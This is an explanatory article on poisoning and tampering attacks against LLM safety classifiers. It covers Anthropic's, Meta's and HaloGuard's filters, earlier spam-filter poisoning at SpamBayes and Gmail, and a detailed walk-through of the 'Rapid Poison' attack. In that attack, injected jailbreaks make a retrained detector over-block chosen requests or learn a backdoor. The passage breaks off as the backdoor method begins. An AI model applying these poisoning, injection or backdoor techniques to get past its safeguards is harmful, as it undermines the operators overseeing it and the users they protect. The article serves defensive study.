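# Data poisoning and tampering attacks on the safety classifiers in LLM products

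## What a safeguard classifier is and where an attacker can reach it

A safeguard classifier is a model that labels the requests or answers in an AI product as safe or unsafe, so that the product can block the unsafe ones. It runs beside the main large language model (LLM), which writes the answers, and is usually much smaller. Developers add it because LLMs do not reliably refuse harmful requests on their own. Users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an LLM to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and some jailbreaks work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone withstood 14% of the attempts. With one classifier on its inputs and another on its outputs, it withstood 95%.

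Attackers have reason to corrupt a classifier that provides so much of the protection, and they can do so in two ways. Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Tampering means directly changing a trained classifier's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), files, settings or surrounding code.

Three systems show the range of designs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company does not release, guard its Claude models. Sharma and colleagues described the first version in January 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less compute. Anthropic has since retrained the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model, for cybersecurity requests in June 2026 and for biology in August.

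Meta makes Llama Guard and lets developers download the weights. Version 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. In 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still listed it as the company's latest safeguard model. The third system, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), comes from the firm Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India. It applies Anthropic's method in two small models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that anyone can download. The July 2026 release classifies only requests, and a classifier for answers is planned.

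### From score to block

A classifier can filter the main LLM's input, its output, or both. Meta's documentation page *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes the tradeoff. An input filter catches an unsafe request before the LLM has written anything. An output filter lets the LLM try to answer an unsafe request safely, and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe.

The first Constitutional Classifiers used an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scored the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut it off as soon as a score crossed the limit. Cunningham and colleagues then found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a harmless-looking document, or have the LLM answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the request. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request.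 High-risk failures per thousand attack queries fell by about half.

Behind the label there is nearly always a number. Llama Guard is an LLM that writes the word "safe" or "unsafe", and Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how to get a score out of the previous version: take the probability of "unsafe" as the first token. Call the score s(x) for an input x. The operator picks a threshold t, and the product blocks x when s(x) is at or above t. Two error rates follow from that choice:

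- The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier labels safe, those with s(x) < t.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier labels unsafe, those with s(x) ≥ t.

Raising t blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones pass. No value of t eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests, which they never do in practice. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than half a percentage point of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set looser limits for two other sets of harmless prompts.

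The 2026 system works in two stages to save computing power. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main LLM's internal activations, scores every exchange. When the score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes on to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

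Cunningham and colleagues ran this system silently on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. An exchange with a low probe score never reaches the second classifier, so an attacker who wants harmful requests to pass needs to corrupt only the probe, a consequence the paper does not discuss.

A product can respond to a flag in ways other than refusal. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists modifying the answer, ending the session, and passing the case to a human reviewer. When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, a less capable Claude model answers it instead.

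### How developers build one

Building a safeguard classifier starts with a written policy. Llama Guard 4's policy has 14 hazard categories, from violent crime to the abuse of code interpreters. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution, and it lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories.

The training examples come next, each with a label. Most of Sharma and colleagues' examples were synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. The researchers had a version of the LLM without safety training write requests across the constitution's categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each. They also translated and paraphrased the results and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques. To reduce false positives, they added a pool of harmless text bought from outside contractors rather than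 taken from customers' conversations.

HaloGuard's developers generated about 1.26 million records, including those held out for testing, and gave every harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Meta relied more on people. It reused the data behind Llama Guard 3 and added new examples, some written in other languages by expert annotators and others translated from English. Reusing data saves work, but any poison in the old data would carry over to the new version.

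Developers usually build a classifier from a base model, a pretrained LLM that can already handle language. They fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on the labelled examples until it predicts the labels well. Anthropic starts from its own small Claude models, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and HaloGuard's developers used Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A quicker option is to instruct a general LLM to label text. This "prompted" classifier has no fine-tuning data to poison, but its instructions are another setting that an attacker could change.

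Then the developer measures both error rates on examples kept out of training. On English answers in Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones, a false negative rate of 31%, with a false positive rate of 11%. In seven other languages it caught only 43%. The smaller HaloGuard model averaged a false negative rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3% over seven public benchmarks of requests. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They also don't predict error rates on ordinary traffic, where most requests are far from the boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that when its developers reviewed the harmful prompts their model had apparently missed, they concluded that most were mislabeled in the benchmark. If honest mistakes are that common in safety data, a label that someone flipped on purpose will not stand out.

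Developers keep updating a classifier after deployment because the policy changes and users find new jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one full update. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked harmful and dual-use research requests. Smaller repairs are faster. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that adjustments to fix a newly found vulnerability take one to ten days in many cases.

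### Who can write to each stage

An attacker needs write access to at least one of these stages, and quite different people have it.

| Stage | What a change there affects | Who can make one |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What counts as unsafe | Staff |
| Base model | Weights that the classifier inherits | The model's publisher, or someone who takes over its account |
| Training examples | Texts and labels | Data suppliers, annotators, whoever controls the model that writes synthetic data, and the public where developers collect its prompts |
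| Fine-tuning and testing | Training code, thresholds, measured error rates | Staff, and publishers of outside test sets |
| Deployment | Weight files, settings, the code that acts on a score | Staff, holders of cloud credentials, and publishers of ready-made classifiers or adapters (small files of weight changes) |
| Updates | Any of the above, often at speed | All of these people again, with the public supplying new jailbreaks |

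Whether the public can reach a classifier's training data depends on seemingly minor choices about where that data comes from. Sharma and colleagues kept customers' conversations out of their pool of harmless training data, which closed the most obvious route. But Anthropic also pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on data from attackers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". That wording implies that other attackers' exchanges do enter the training set. The same paper proposes, as future work, training data that better represents production traffic. This could well reduce errors, but if the data came from real conversations, any user could add text to the training set.

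Test sets are an easily overlooked point of attack. A developer who sets the classifier's threshold using a public collection such as WildChat is trusting whoever assembled it. An attacker who added enough harmless-looking conversations that the classifier scores highly would push the developer to raise the threshold, which would let more harmful requests pass without any change to the classifier's weights.

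Deploying a classifier involves people who have no part in training it. During tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on everything. The cause was a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The error was accidental, but an insider could deliberately add a very similar one without changing the model itself.

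Attackers can also exploit exemptions. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use models without the real-time classifiers, so a thief with one of these customers' access keys would not need to poison or tamper with the classifiers. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for markets where such stolen keys are sold.

### Evasion leaves the classifier intact

Most attacks on safeguard classifiers are evasion, not poisoning or tampering. The attacker changes only the input, looking for wording that an intact classifier scores too low. Evasion includes all jailbreaks that get past a classifier, as well as prompt injection aimed at the classifier, in which it follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its operator. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to prompt injection because it is an LLM.

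Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a typical case of evasion. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Developers usually respond to evasion this way, by identifying the technique and training against it. The same approach can fail against poisoning, because retraining on a data set that still contains the poisoned examples will probably reintroduce the flaw.

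Evasion has also become harder, at least against the best systems. Paid attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues define this as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The disguises that attackers use can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked plainly, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the request and garbled the answer.

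A backdoor would spare an attacker most of this work. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, style or topic. A backdoored safeguard classifier usually labels a harmful request "safe" if it contains the trigger, and gives every other request the label it would have got anyway. The attacker does the hard work once, by poisoning or tampering, and can then make harmful requests in plain language. A short trigger has little or no effect on how well the main LLM answers.

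### Two goals, and a worked example

An attacker's obvious goal is to get harmful requests past the classifier. They can do this by making the classifier worse at everything, or by planting a backdoor that only people who know the trigger can use.

An attacker's other goal is to make the classifier block harmless requests. This also weakens safety, because operators loosen or remove a filter that blocks too much. Anthropic has faced strong pressure to do so even without an attacker. The first prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on its chatbot site, Claude.ai, a rate that Sharma and colleagues called impractical. The next version added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues listed that increase among the things that had limited its use. Claude Fable 5 went on sale with a filter that blocked almost all biology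 questions; two months later Anthropic narrowed the filter and cut those blocks by about 85%.

If a classifier blocks too many harmless requests, Anthropic has the resources to rewrite the policy and retrain the classifier. A small company that has downloaded a classifier may have only two quick remedies, raising the blocking threshold or turning the classifier off, and both let more harmful requests through.

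The two attacks look different to an operator. If a product receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has a false negative rate of 5%, then 50 harmful requests pass on an ordinary day.

Now suppose the classifier has a backdoor whose trigger always works, and 10 of the 1,000 harmful requests contain the trigger. All 10 pass, as do 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The total is about 60, so the actual false negative rate rises from 5% to about 6%. The operator doesn't know the trigger, so the test set doesn't contain it and the measured rate stays at 5%. The daily count of blocks doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because a drop of ten among some 950 blocked harmful requests is within normal day-to-day variation.

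A separate monitor has a better chance of detecting misuse that a backdoored classifier misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, in which a short instruction added after each answer has Claude assess the conversation. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%, and since June 2026 it has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. A backdoor in the safeguard classifier would not normally affect this check unless the same poisoned source had reached both models.

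Over-blocking is easy to see. The product in the example receives 999,000 harmless requests a day, so an attack that adds half a percentage point to the false positive rate blocks about 5,000 more of them. At the 0.05% flag rate of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers, a classifier would flag only 500 requests in a million, harmful and harmless together. Any operator would notice 5,000 extra blocks a day, and many of the affected users would complain. This attacker does not need secrecy, because the complaints push the operator to loosen the filter.

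## Poisoned spam filters, in the laboratory and at Gmail

Email providers dealt with data poisoning long before LLM products existed. A spam filter is a classifier that labels incoming email as spam or legitimate. Spammers keep changing what they write, so developers retrain the filter on recent mail, including mail the spammers wrote. A jailbreak detector retrained on new attacks has a similar weakness, as Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026).

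In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much damage such an attacker could do to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that runs SpamBayes on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the messages received.

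The attacker in this scenario can only send email. They choose the text of each message but not its headers, and the organisation always correctly labels their messages as spam. The attack still works because SpamBayes treats every word in a spam message as slight evidence of spam. An attacker can therefore fill messages with words that legitimate mail uses, and after retraining, the filter starts to block legitimate mail.

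The attacker may want the victim to switch the filter off or to miss particular messages. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competitors' bids.

### How 1% of the mail can change the filter

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Let p_spam be the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and p_legit the share of legitimate ones that do. The raw score is then:

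score = p_spam / (p_spam + p_legit)

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word might appear in 5 of the spam messages and 45 of the legitimate ones. That is 0.1% of the spam and 0.9% of the legitimate messages, so the word's score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10, and the filter treats the word as good evidence that a message is legitimate.

Now the attacker sends 100 messages that contain the word. The training set then has 5,100 spam messages, and 105 of them, about 2.06%, contain the word. The share of legitimate messages that contain it is still 0.9%. The new score is 2.06 / (2.06 + 0.9), or about 0.70, so the word is now evidence of spam.

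The attacker wrote just 1% of the training mail, but a word's score depends only on the messages that contain it, and the attacker wrote 100 of the 150 that contain this word. A common word's score is much harder to change. A word that appears in 200 spam and 1,800 legitimate messages also starts at 0.10, but the same 100 attack messages raise its score only to 0.14. Rare words are vulnerable because their scores are based on so few untampered messages, and a single long message can contain tens of thousands of rare words.

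SpamBayes makes one adjustment before it uses a score. It pulls the score towards a preset guess, strongly for a word it has hardly seen and very little for one it has seen in 50 messages. It then picks up to 150 words from the new email, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H is close to 1 when the words suggest spam, and S is close to 1 when they suggest legitimate mail. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

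Combining the word scores makes the damage worse. Suppose an email has 20 words that count, each with a score of 0.10. Its combined score is almost exactly 0. If the attack raises all 20 scores to 0.70, the combined score rises to just over 0.9, and the email goes to the spam folder. A single word at 0.70 is weak evidence of spam, but Fisher's method assumes that the words are independent, so it treats 20 such words together as near-certain evidence.

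### What the attacks achieved

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried this "dictionary attack" with an English word list of 98,568 entries. They also tried the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because these include slang and misspellings found in real email. The clean training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the energy company Enron's emails.

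With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary version did less damage, but the researchers still thought most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. They considered an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a "spam" label, because a user who has to search a second folder saves little time.

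The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the mail, the Usenet messages held about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. Anyone who looked at message sizes would notice. The researchers thought an attacker could adjust the messages to get past such a check, but they didn't test this. Spreading the same words over shorter messages would take many more messages.

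The "focused attack" uses fewer words but requires the attacker to know more about the target email. The attacker guesses some of the words in one future email, such as the names of a rival firm and its products, and sends spam containing them. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000, an increase of 6%. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, SpamBayes changed its label for 60% of the targets. With half the words guessed and 100 attack messages, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

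### Rejecting harmful messages, or moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), checks each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on 50 other messages. After five rounds with different samples, the defender discards the new message if it clearly made the filter worse.

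RONI caught every dictionary message, across seven variants of the attack, and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, the least harmful attack message made the filter correctly label 6.8 fewer legitimate messages, compared with 4.4 fewer for the most harmful ordinary spam message. RONI needs ten training runs for each candidate message. These take little computing time for a filter that counts words, but not for a classifier fine-tuned from an LLM.

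RONI failed against the focused attack. A focused attack message harms the filtering of one future email, and the 50 test messages probably contain nothing like that email. This kind of check would miss a backdoor in a safeguard classifier for the same reason.

The second defence keeps the poisoned messages in the training data but adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher. The researchers trained SpamBayes on half of the mail, scored the other half, and used those scores to set both thresholds. The filter then sent no legitimate mail to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail.

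A decade later, *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) tried to separate the attack from real spam. It lets a filter treat "spam" as a mixture of two kinds of message, each with its own word statistics. The attack messages fell almost entirely into the second kind, and the statistics for real spam hardly changed. Accuracy stayed around 90% under attacks that made an ordinary filter's accuracy drop rapidly. However, these attack messages were random strings of dictionary words, and messages that imitated real spam more closely would be harder to separate from it.

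### False reports at Gmail

In the Berkeley experiments, the attack messages were labelled "spam", so they made the filter misclassify legitimate mail. An attacker who wants spam delivered would do better to train the filter on spam labelled as legitimate. Spammers could apply that label themselves once webmail services added a "not spam" button and used the clicks to improve their filters.

Spammers were exploiting "not spam" buttons by 2011. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so the provider took longer to block the computers sending it. The researchers' detection method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

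Google has described similar attacks on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his anti-abuse work at the company, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is first-hand evidence that attackers repeatedly try to poison a classifier in everyday use, but an outsider can't tell whether Gmail's defences stopped all four attacks or whether some worked for a while. Bursztein calls the events attempts and gives no figures for the false reports, the accounts involved, any change in the filter's error rates or the extra spam that reached users. He also doesn't explain how Google noticed the attacks.

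He recommends three defences against this kind of poisoning, without saying which of them Gmail used against these four attempts:

- **Limit each reporter's weight.** No small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples per user, or count each further report from the same user for less.
- **Compare the retrained filter with the last one.** The developer can run both on the same traffic while only the old one acts on its labels, try the new one on a fraction of users, or test it on past data.
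- **Keep a "golden" test set.** This is a curated collection of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify accurately before release.

If 1,000 accounts each report 500 spam messages as legitimate, they add 500,000 false labels. With a cap of five reports per account, they add only 5,000, and the attacker would need 100,000 accounts to reach the original number. That is expensive, but Ramachandran and colleagues found more than a million potentially compromised accounts at one provider. Bursztein also observes that limits on how often each account may use a service have encouraged a black market in accounts. A cap therefore works best alongside some way of finding accounts that act together.

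Comparing versions is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know what the poison looks like. The developer can have someone read a sample of the messages that the old filter blocked and the new one would deliver. At Gmail, that sample would probably include the spammers' own messages, since they were already sending them. A backdoor whose trigger no one has used yet would not show up. Slow poisoning could also go unnoticed if each version differs only slightly from the last, so it makes sense to compare with a much older version as well. The golden set helps here because it stays fixed while the training data changes, but it covers only the attacks its makers thought of.

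Attackers also use false reports in the other direction, to get legitimate content removed. Bursztein describes black-market advice on using Google to take out a competitor. He recommends never penalizing content on the basis of reports alone, and first checking whether the reports are genuine and whether other signals support them. The same caution applies to an LLM product that lets users dispute a block. If the developer adds every disputed request to the training set as "safe", attackers can use the dispute button to mislabel harmful requests, just as they can use "not spam" to mislabel spam.

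### Later cases

No later public account appears to confirm a campaign to poison a deployed content-moderation or abuse classifier through its training data. This is only weak evidence that such campaigns are rare, because companies have little reason to disclose them and a successful one might go unnoticed. Laboratory research on the threat has continued. For example, *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted attack on classifiers that detect misogynistic language.

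The nearest documented incident involves malware. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment. Someone had uploaded many altered copies of the same program to VirusTotal, where security companies share suspicious files. According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an earlier text on the incident, several companies began to classify the copies as ransomware even though most of them wouldn't run, and the copies poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise that family. Neither account gives a motive or measures any harm to the companies' detection rates.

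Companies have also openly sold services that manipulate Gmail's feedback. Warm-up services make a new email account look trustworthy before its owner sends advertising. GMass, which sells mass-mailing software for Gmail, explained that these tools send messages among their customers' accounts, open them, answer some, and mark any that land in the spam folder as "not spam". Its own service covered more than 80,000 accounts at a time. GMass closed it on January 31, 2023, after Google threatened to cut off the company's access to the Gmail API. Growbots, another company, received a similar notice and planned to end its Gmail warm-up service in June 2023, as Traczyk wrote in *We're disabling warm up for Gmail*.

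These services aim to improve the sender's reputation. They aren't proven cases of poisoning, because Google hasn't said whether their false signals also enter the training data for the filter that reads message text. But they show how cheaply someone can organise tens of thousands of real accounts to give false feedback. The trade continued despite pressure from Google, whose own marketplace for Gmail add-ons still listed WarmInbox in November 2025. WarmInbox offers simulated opens, clicks and replies from a network of inboxes.

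## Poisoning a jailbreak detector that retrains on new attacks

Like spammers, people who write jailbreaks can supply some of the data that trains the classifier meant to stop them. When a jailbreak gets past a safeguard classifier, the developer can collect it, have an LLM write many variants, and fine-tune the classifier on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a quick way to block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

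Retraining a detector on new attacks lets attackers add examples to its training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang and colleagues controlled 18 of 900 collected jailbreaks, which was enough to make the retrained classifier block 98% of questions about professional law or, in a separate attack, miss 96% of harmful requests that contained a certain phrase.

### How Rapid Response works

Peng and colleagues doubted that any fixed defence would hold for long, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train against each one. Developers then need a way to recognise successful jailbreaks, such as a slow check that reads the LLM's answers after users have received them.

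The researchers tested the idea on six families of jailbreak. Llama Guard 2, an early 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's classifier, screened requests to three LLMs. For each family, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,000 variants that imitated the style of a collected jailbreak but made a different harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless requests from WildChat. Then they reset its threshold so that the system refused the same share of harmless requests as before.

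After the researchers retrained the detector using one example from each jailbreak family, new jailbreaks from the same families succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Altered versions of the same techniques succeeded 93.6% less often. When the researchers trained only on the collected jailbreaks, 12% of the test jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added 1,000 model-written variants per family. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model they tried than with the weakest, and it didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

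Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it, and called for more research on this.

### How far Anthropic confirms that it uses the method

Huang and colleagues write that production systems, such as Anthropic's safeguards, use Rapid Response. Three documents Anthropic published in May 2025 mostly support this, but none describes a live classifier updated this way.

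Anthropic's safeguards report describes two tiers of response to a new jailbreak. In the first, which often takes one to ten days, staff adjust the classifiers without major changes to the rest of the system. The second, for sophisticated attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness, takes weeks to months and may involve new defence techniques or a new architecture. Anthropic doesn't name a training method in its description of either tier. Later in the report, it writes that it "can use" variants written by an LLM, and refers readers to the paper by Peng and colleagues, whose authors include Anthropic researchers.

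In a test described in the same report, staff took about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier version of the classifiers and split them in half by date. Training on variants of the older half cut the success rate of the newer attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one to two hours to evaluate, although putting it into production could take days longer. Retraining also led to more harmless material being blocked, with the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

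In a companion report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic commits to applying rapid response techniques to new jailbreaks, aiming to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks". It also writes, in the present tense, that it trains a classifier on jailbreaks written by an LLM. In the public announcement, Anthropic writes only that it believes it can fix jailbreaks quickly with "methods including" such training.

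Anthropic had built and tested the method and planned to use it. But the three documents don't identify the model that writes the variants or explain how staff check a collected jailbreak before using it, and both details affect whether poisoning would work. The documents also predate the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026.

The safeguards report lists where Anthropic looks for jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks they report, runs slower classifiers over past conversations, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. People who want the rewards must apply for an invitation, so an attacker who did so would leave some record of their identity. They would reveal much less by posting a jailbreak on a forum, or by trying it on the product and waiting for the slower classifiers to flag it.

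### How 18 jailbreaks become 60 training examples

The attacker in *Rapid Poison* can submit jailbreaks and edit their text, but cannot change the harmless training examples, the labels or the base model. Each edited jailbreak must remain harmful and keep its original goal, because otherwise the developer would have no reason to collect it.

Huang and colleagues built their own copy of the pipeline. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, and versions of Google's Gemini wrote the variants. The researchers chose Gemini because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the task. They began with 300 jailbreaks from each of three families:

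- PAIR, in which an attacking LLM rewrites a request until it works.
- Cipher, which encodes the request.
- Crescendo, which leads the LLM towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

Gemini turned each set of 300 into 1,000 variants. The 900 collected jailbreaks therefore became 3,000 unsafe examples, about 3.33 for each jailbreak. With 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat, the training set had 6,000 examples. If the attacker wants a share p of a training set of N examples, and each jailbreak produces α variants, the number of jailbreaks they must poison is:

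r = p · N / α = 0.01 × 6,000 / 3.33 = 18

Those 18 jailbreaks supply about 60 examples, or 1% of the training set. The exact number varies between 54 and 72, because Gemini used some jailbreaks three times and others four. The attack sometimes fails, so the true poisoning rate is lower. If it worked 80% of the time, the attacker would get 48 examples, or 0.8%.

Huang and colleagues also write that a single crafted input expands into "hundreds" of poisoned training examples, but in their experiment each one produced three or four. The higher figure could be true for a developer who has just found a new kind of jailbreak and has only one example of it. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, one collected jailbreak could lead to 1,000 variants, so a single poisoned text could have affected all of them. The amplification is greatest when the developer is responding to a new kind of jailbreak, which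 is the situation the method was designed for.

To poison a jailbreak, the attacker adds a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. That model then outputs text the attacker chose instead of a real variant, and the pipeline labels the text "unsafe" like everything else the model writes. This lets the attacker get harmless text mislabeled without changing any labels directly. The researchers designed the injection to take effect only while a model is writing variants. At other times the jailbreak works normally, so a developer who tests it finds nothing unusual.

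The researchers had another LLM judge whether the edited jailbreaks still looked genuine. It rated 97% of them harmful, compared with 90% of the unedited PAIR jailbreaks, and found that 88% kept their original goal, compared with 89% of the unedited ones. But the judge only read the text. A stricter developer might run each jailbreak and collect only those that beat the current classifier, which would mean more work for the attacker. The attacker wouldn't need to discover 18 separate techniques, though, since one that works can disguise many different requests.

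### Making harmless requests look unsafe

In the first kind of attack, the attacker injects harmless requests that share a feature, such as a format, a subject or a company's name. Fine-tuning pushes the classifier to use any feature that separates the examples labeled unsafe from those labeled safe. Suppose 60 of the examples labeled unsafe are harmless multiple-choice questions, and only 5 of the 3,000 WildChat requests are in that format. Then 92% of the multiple-choice questions in the training set (60 of 65) are labeled unsafe, and the classifier can match nearly all of their labels by treating the format itself as a sign of danger. Rare words made SpamBayes vulnerable to poisoning for the same reason.

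The idea of forcing a classifier to over-block predates Rapid Poison. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes harmless-looking text of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of requests. That attacker had to insert the text into users' prompt templates or corrupt a model's fine-tuning on the server, whereas Rapid Poison requires only that the developer collect the attacker's jailbreaks.

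With 1% of the training set poisoned, Huang and colleagues got these false positive rates:

| Target of the attack | Harmless requests blocked within the target | Harmless requests blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 0–23% of exam questions in four other formats |
| JSON, a data format | 100% | 0–8% of exam questions in four other formats |
| Plain text | 91% | 0–2% of exam questions in four other formats |
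| One academic subject (average of five attacks) | 78% | 4.7% of questions on other subjects |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% of those that mention Claude or Gemini |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of the exam questions before or after retraining. Attacks on two more formats, HTML and YAML, also reached 100%. The rates were nearly the same on GPQA, a separate set of difficult science questions, so the classifier had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions.

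The researchers describe the spillover between formats as minimal, which is true of every attack except the one on multiple-choice questions. That attack also blocked 22% of plain-text questions and 23% of YAML questions, so an operator would be more likely to notice it.

The share of questions blocked in the targeted subject varied widely, from 98% for professional law and 96% for econometrics to 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. The econometrics attack also blocked some questions in related quantitative subjects.

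### Which figures measure what

The paper gives two results for ChatGPT, 95% and 98%. The 95% comes from an experiment that compared attacks on three product names, and the 98% from one that compared four ways of writing the injected requests, all aimed at ChatGPT. In the second experiment, the best method also made the detector block 19% of requests that mentioned Claude, and the other methods made it block between 47.5% and 70%.

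These numbers also depend on the batch size, which is how many examples the classifier processes before each update to its weights. The experiment that gave 95% used a batch size of 16. With a batch size of eight, the attacks on Claude and Gemini blocked 97% and 98% of their targets, but they also blocked between 30% and 56% of requests about the other assistants, which made them easier to notice.

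The figures for general requests are harder to reconcile. The paper's introduction says that poisoning 1% of the data made the classifier block up to 88% of a broad range of harmless requests. The results section gives 39% to 50% at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a classifier retrained on clean data. The chart of these results in the earlier workshop version lists poisoning rates from 1% to 16.7%, so the 88% probably belongs to one of the higher rates. At 16.7%, the attacker would have written all 300 PAIR jailbreaks, which produce 1,000 of the 6,000 training examples. The 39% to 50% range is safer to cite because the paper reports it for a specific poisoning rate.

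If an attack makes the retrained classifier block every multiple-choice question, a developer who compares it with the previous classifier on the same traffic should easily notice. An attack that targets one small company's name could go unnoticed, because few requests would mention that name. If the attack affects general requests, resetting the threshold as Peng and colleagues did could loosen the classifier and let more jailbreaks through. Huang and colleagues list this among the attacker's possible aims.

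### How a missing concept becomes a sign of safety

The second kind of attack creates a backdoor. This is harder under these rules because the attacker wants the classifier to learn that some trigger means "safe", but everything they add to the training set gets the label "unsafe".

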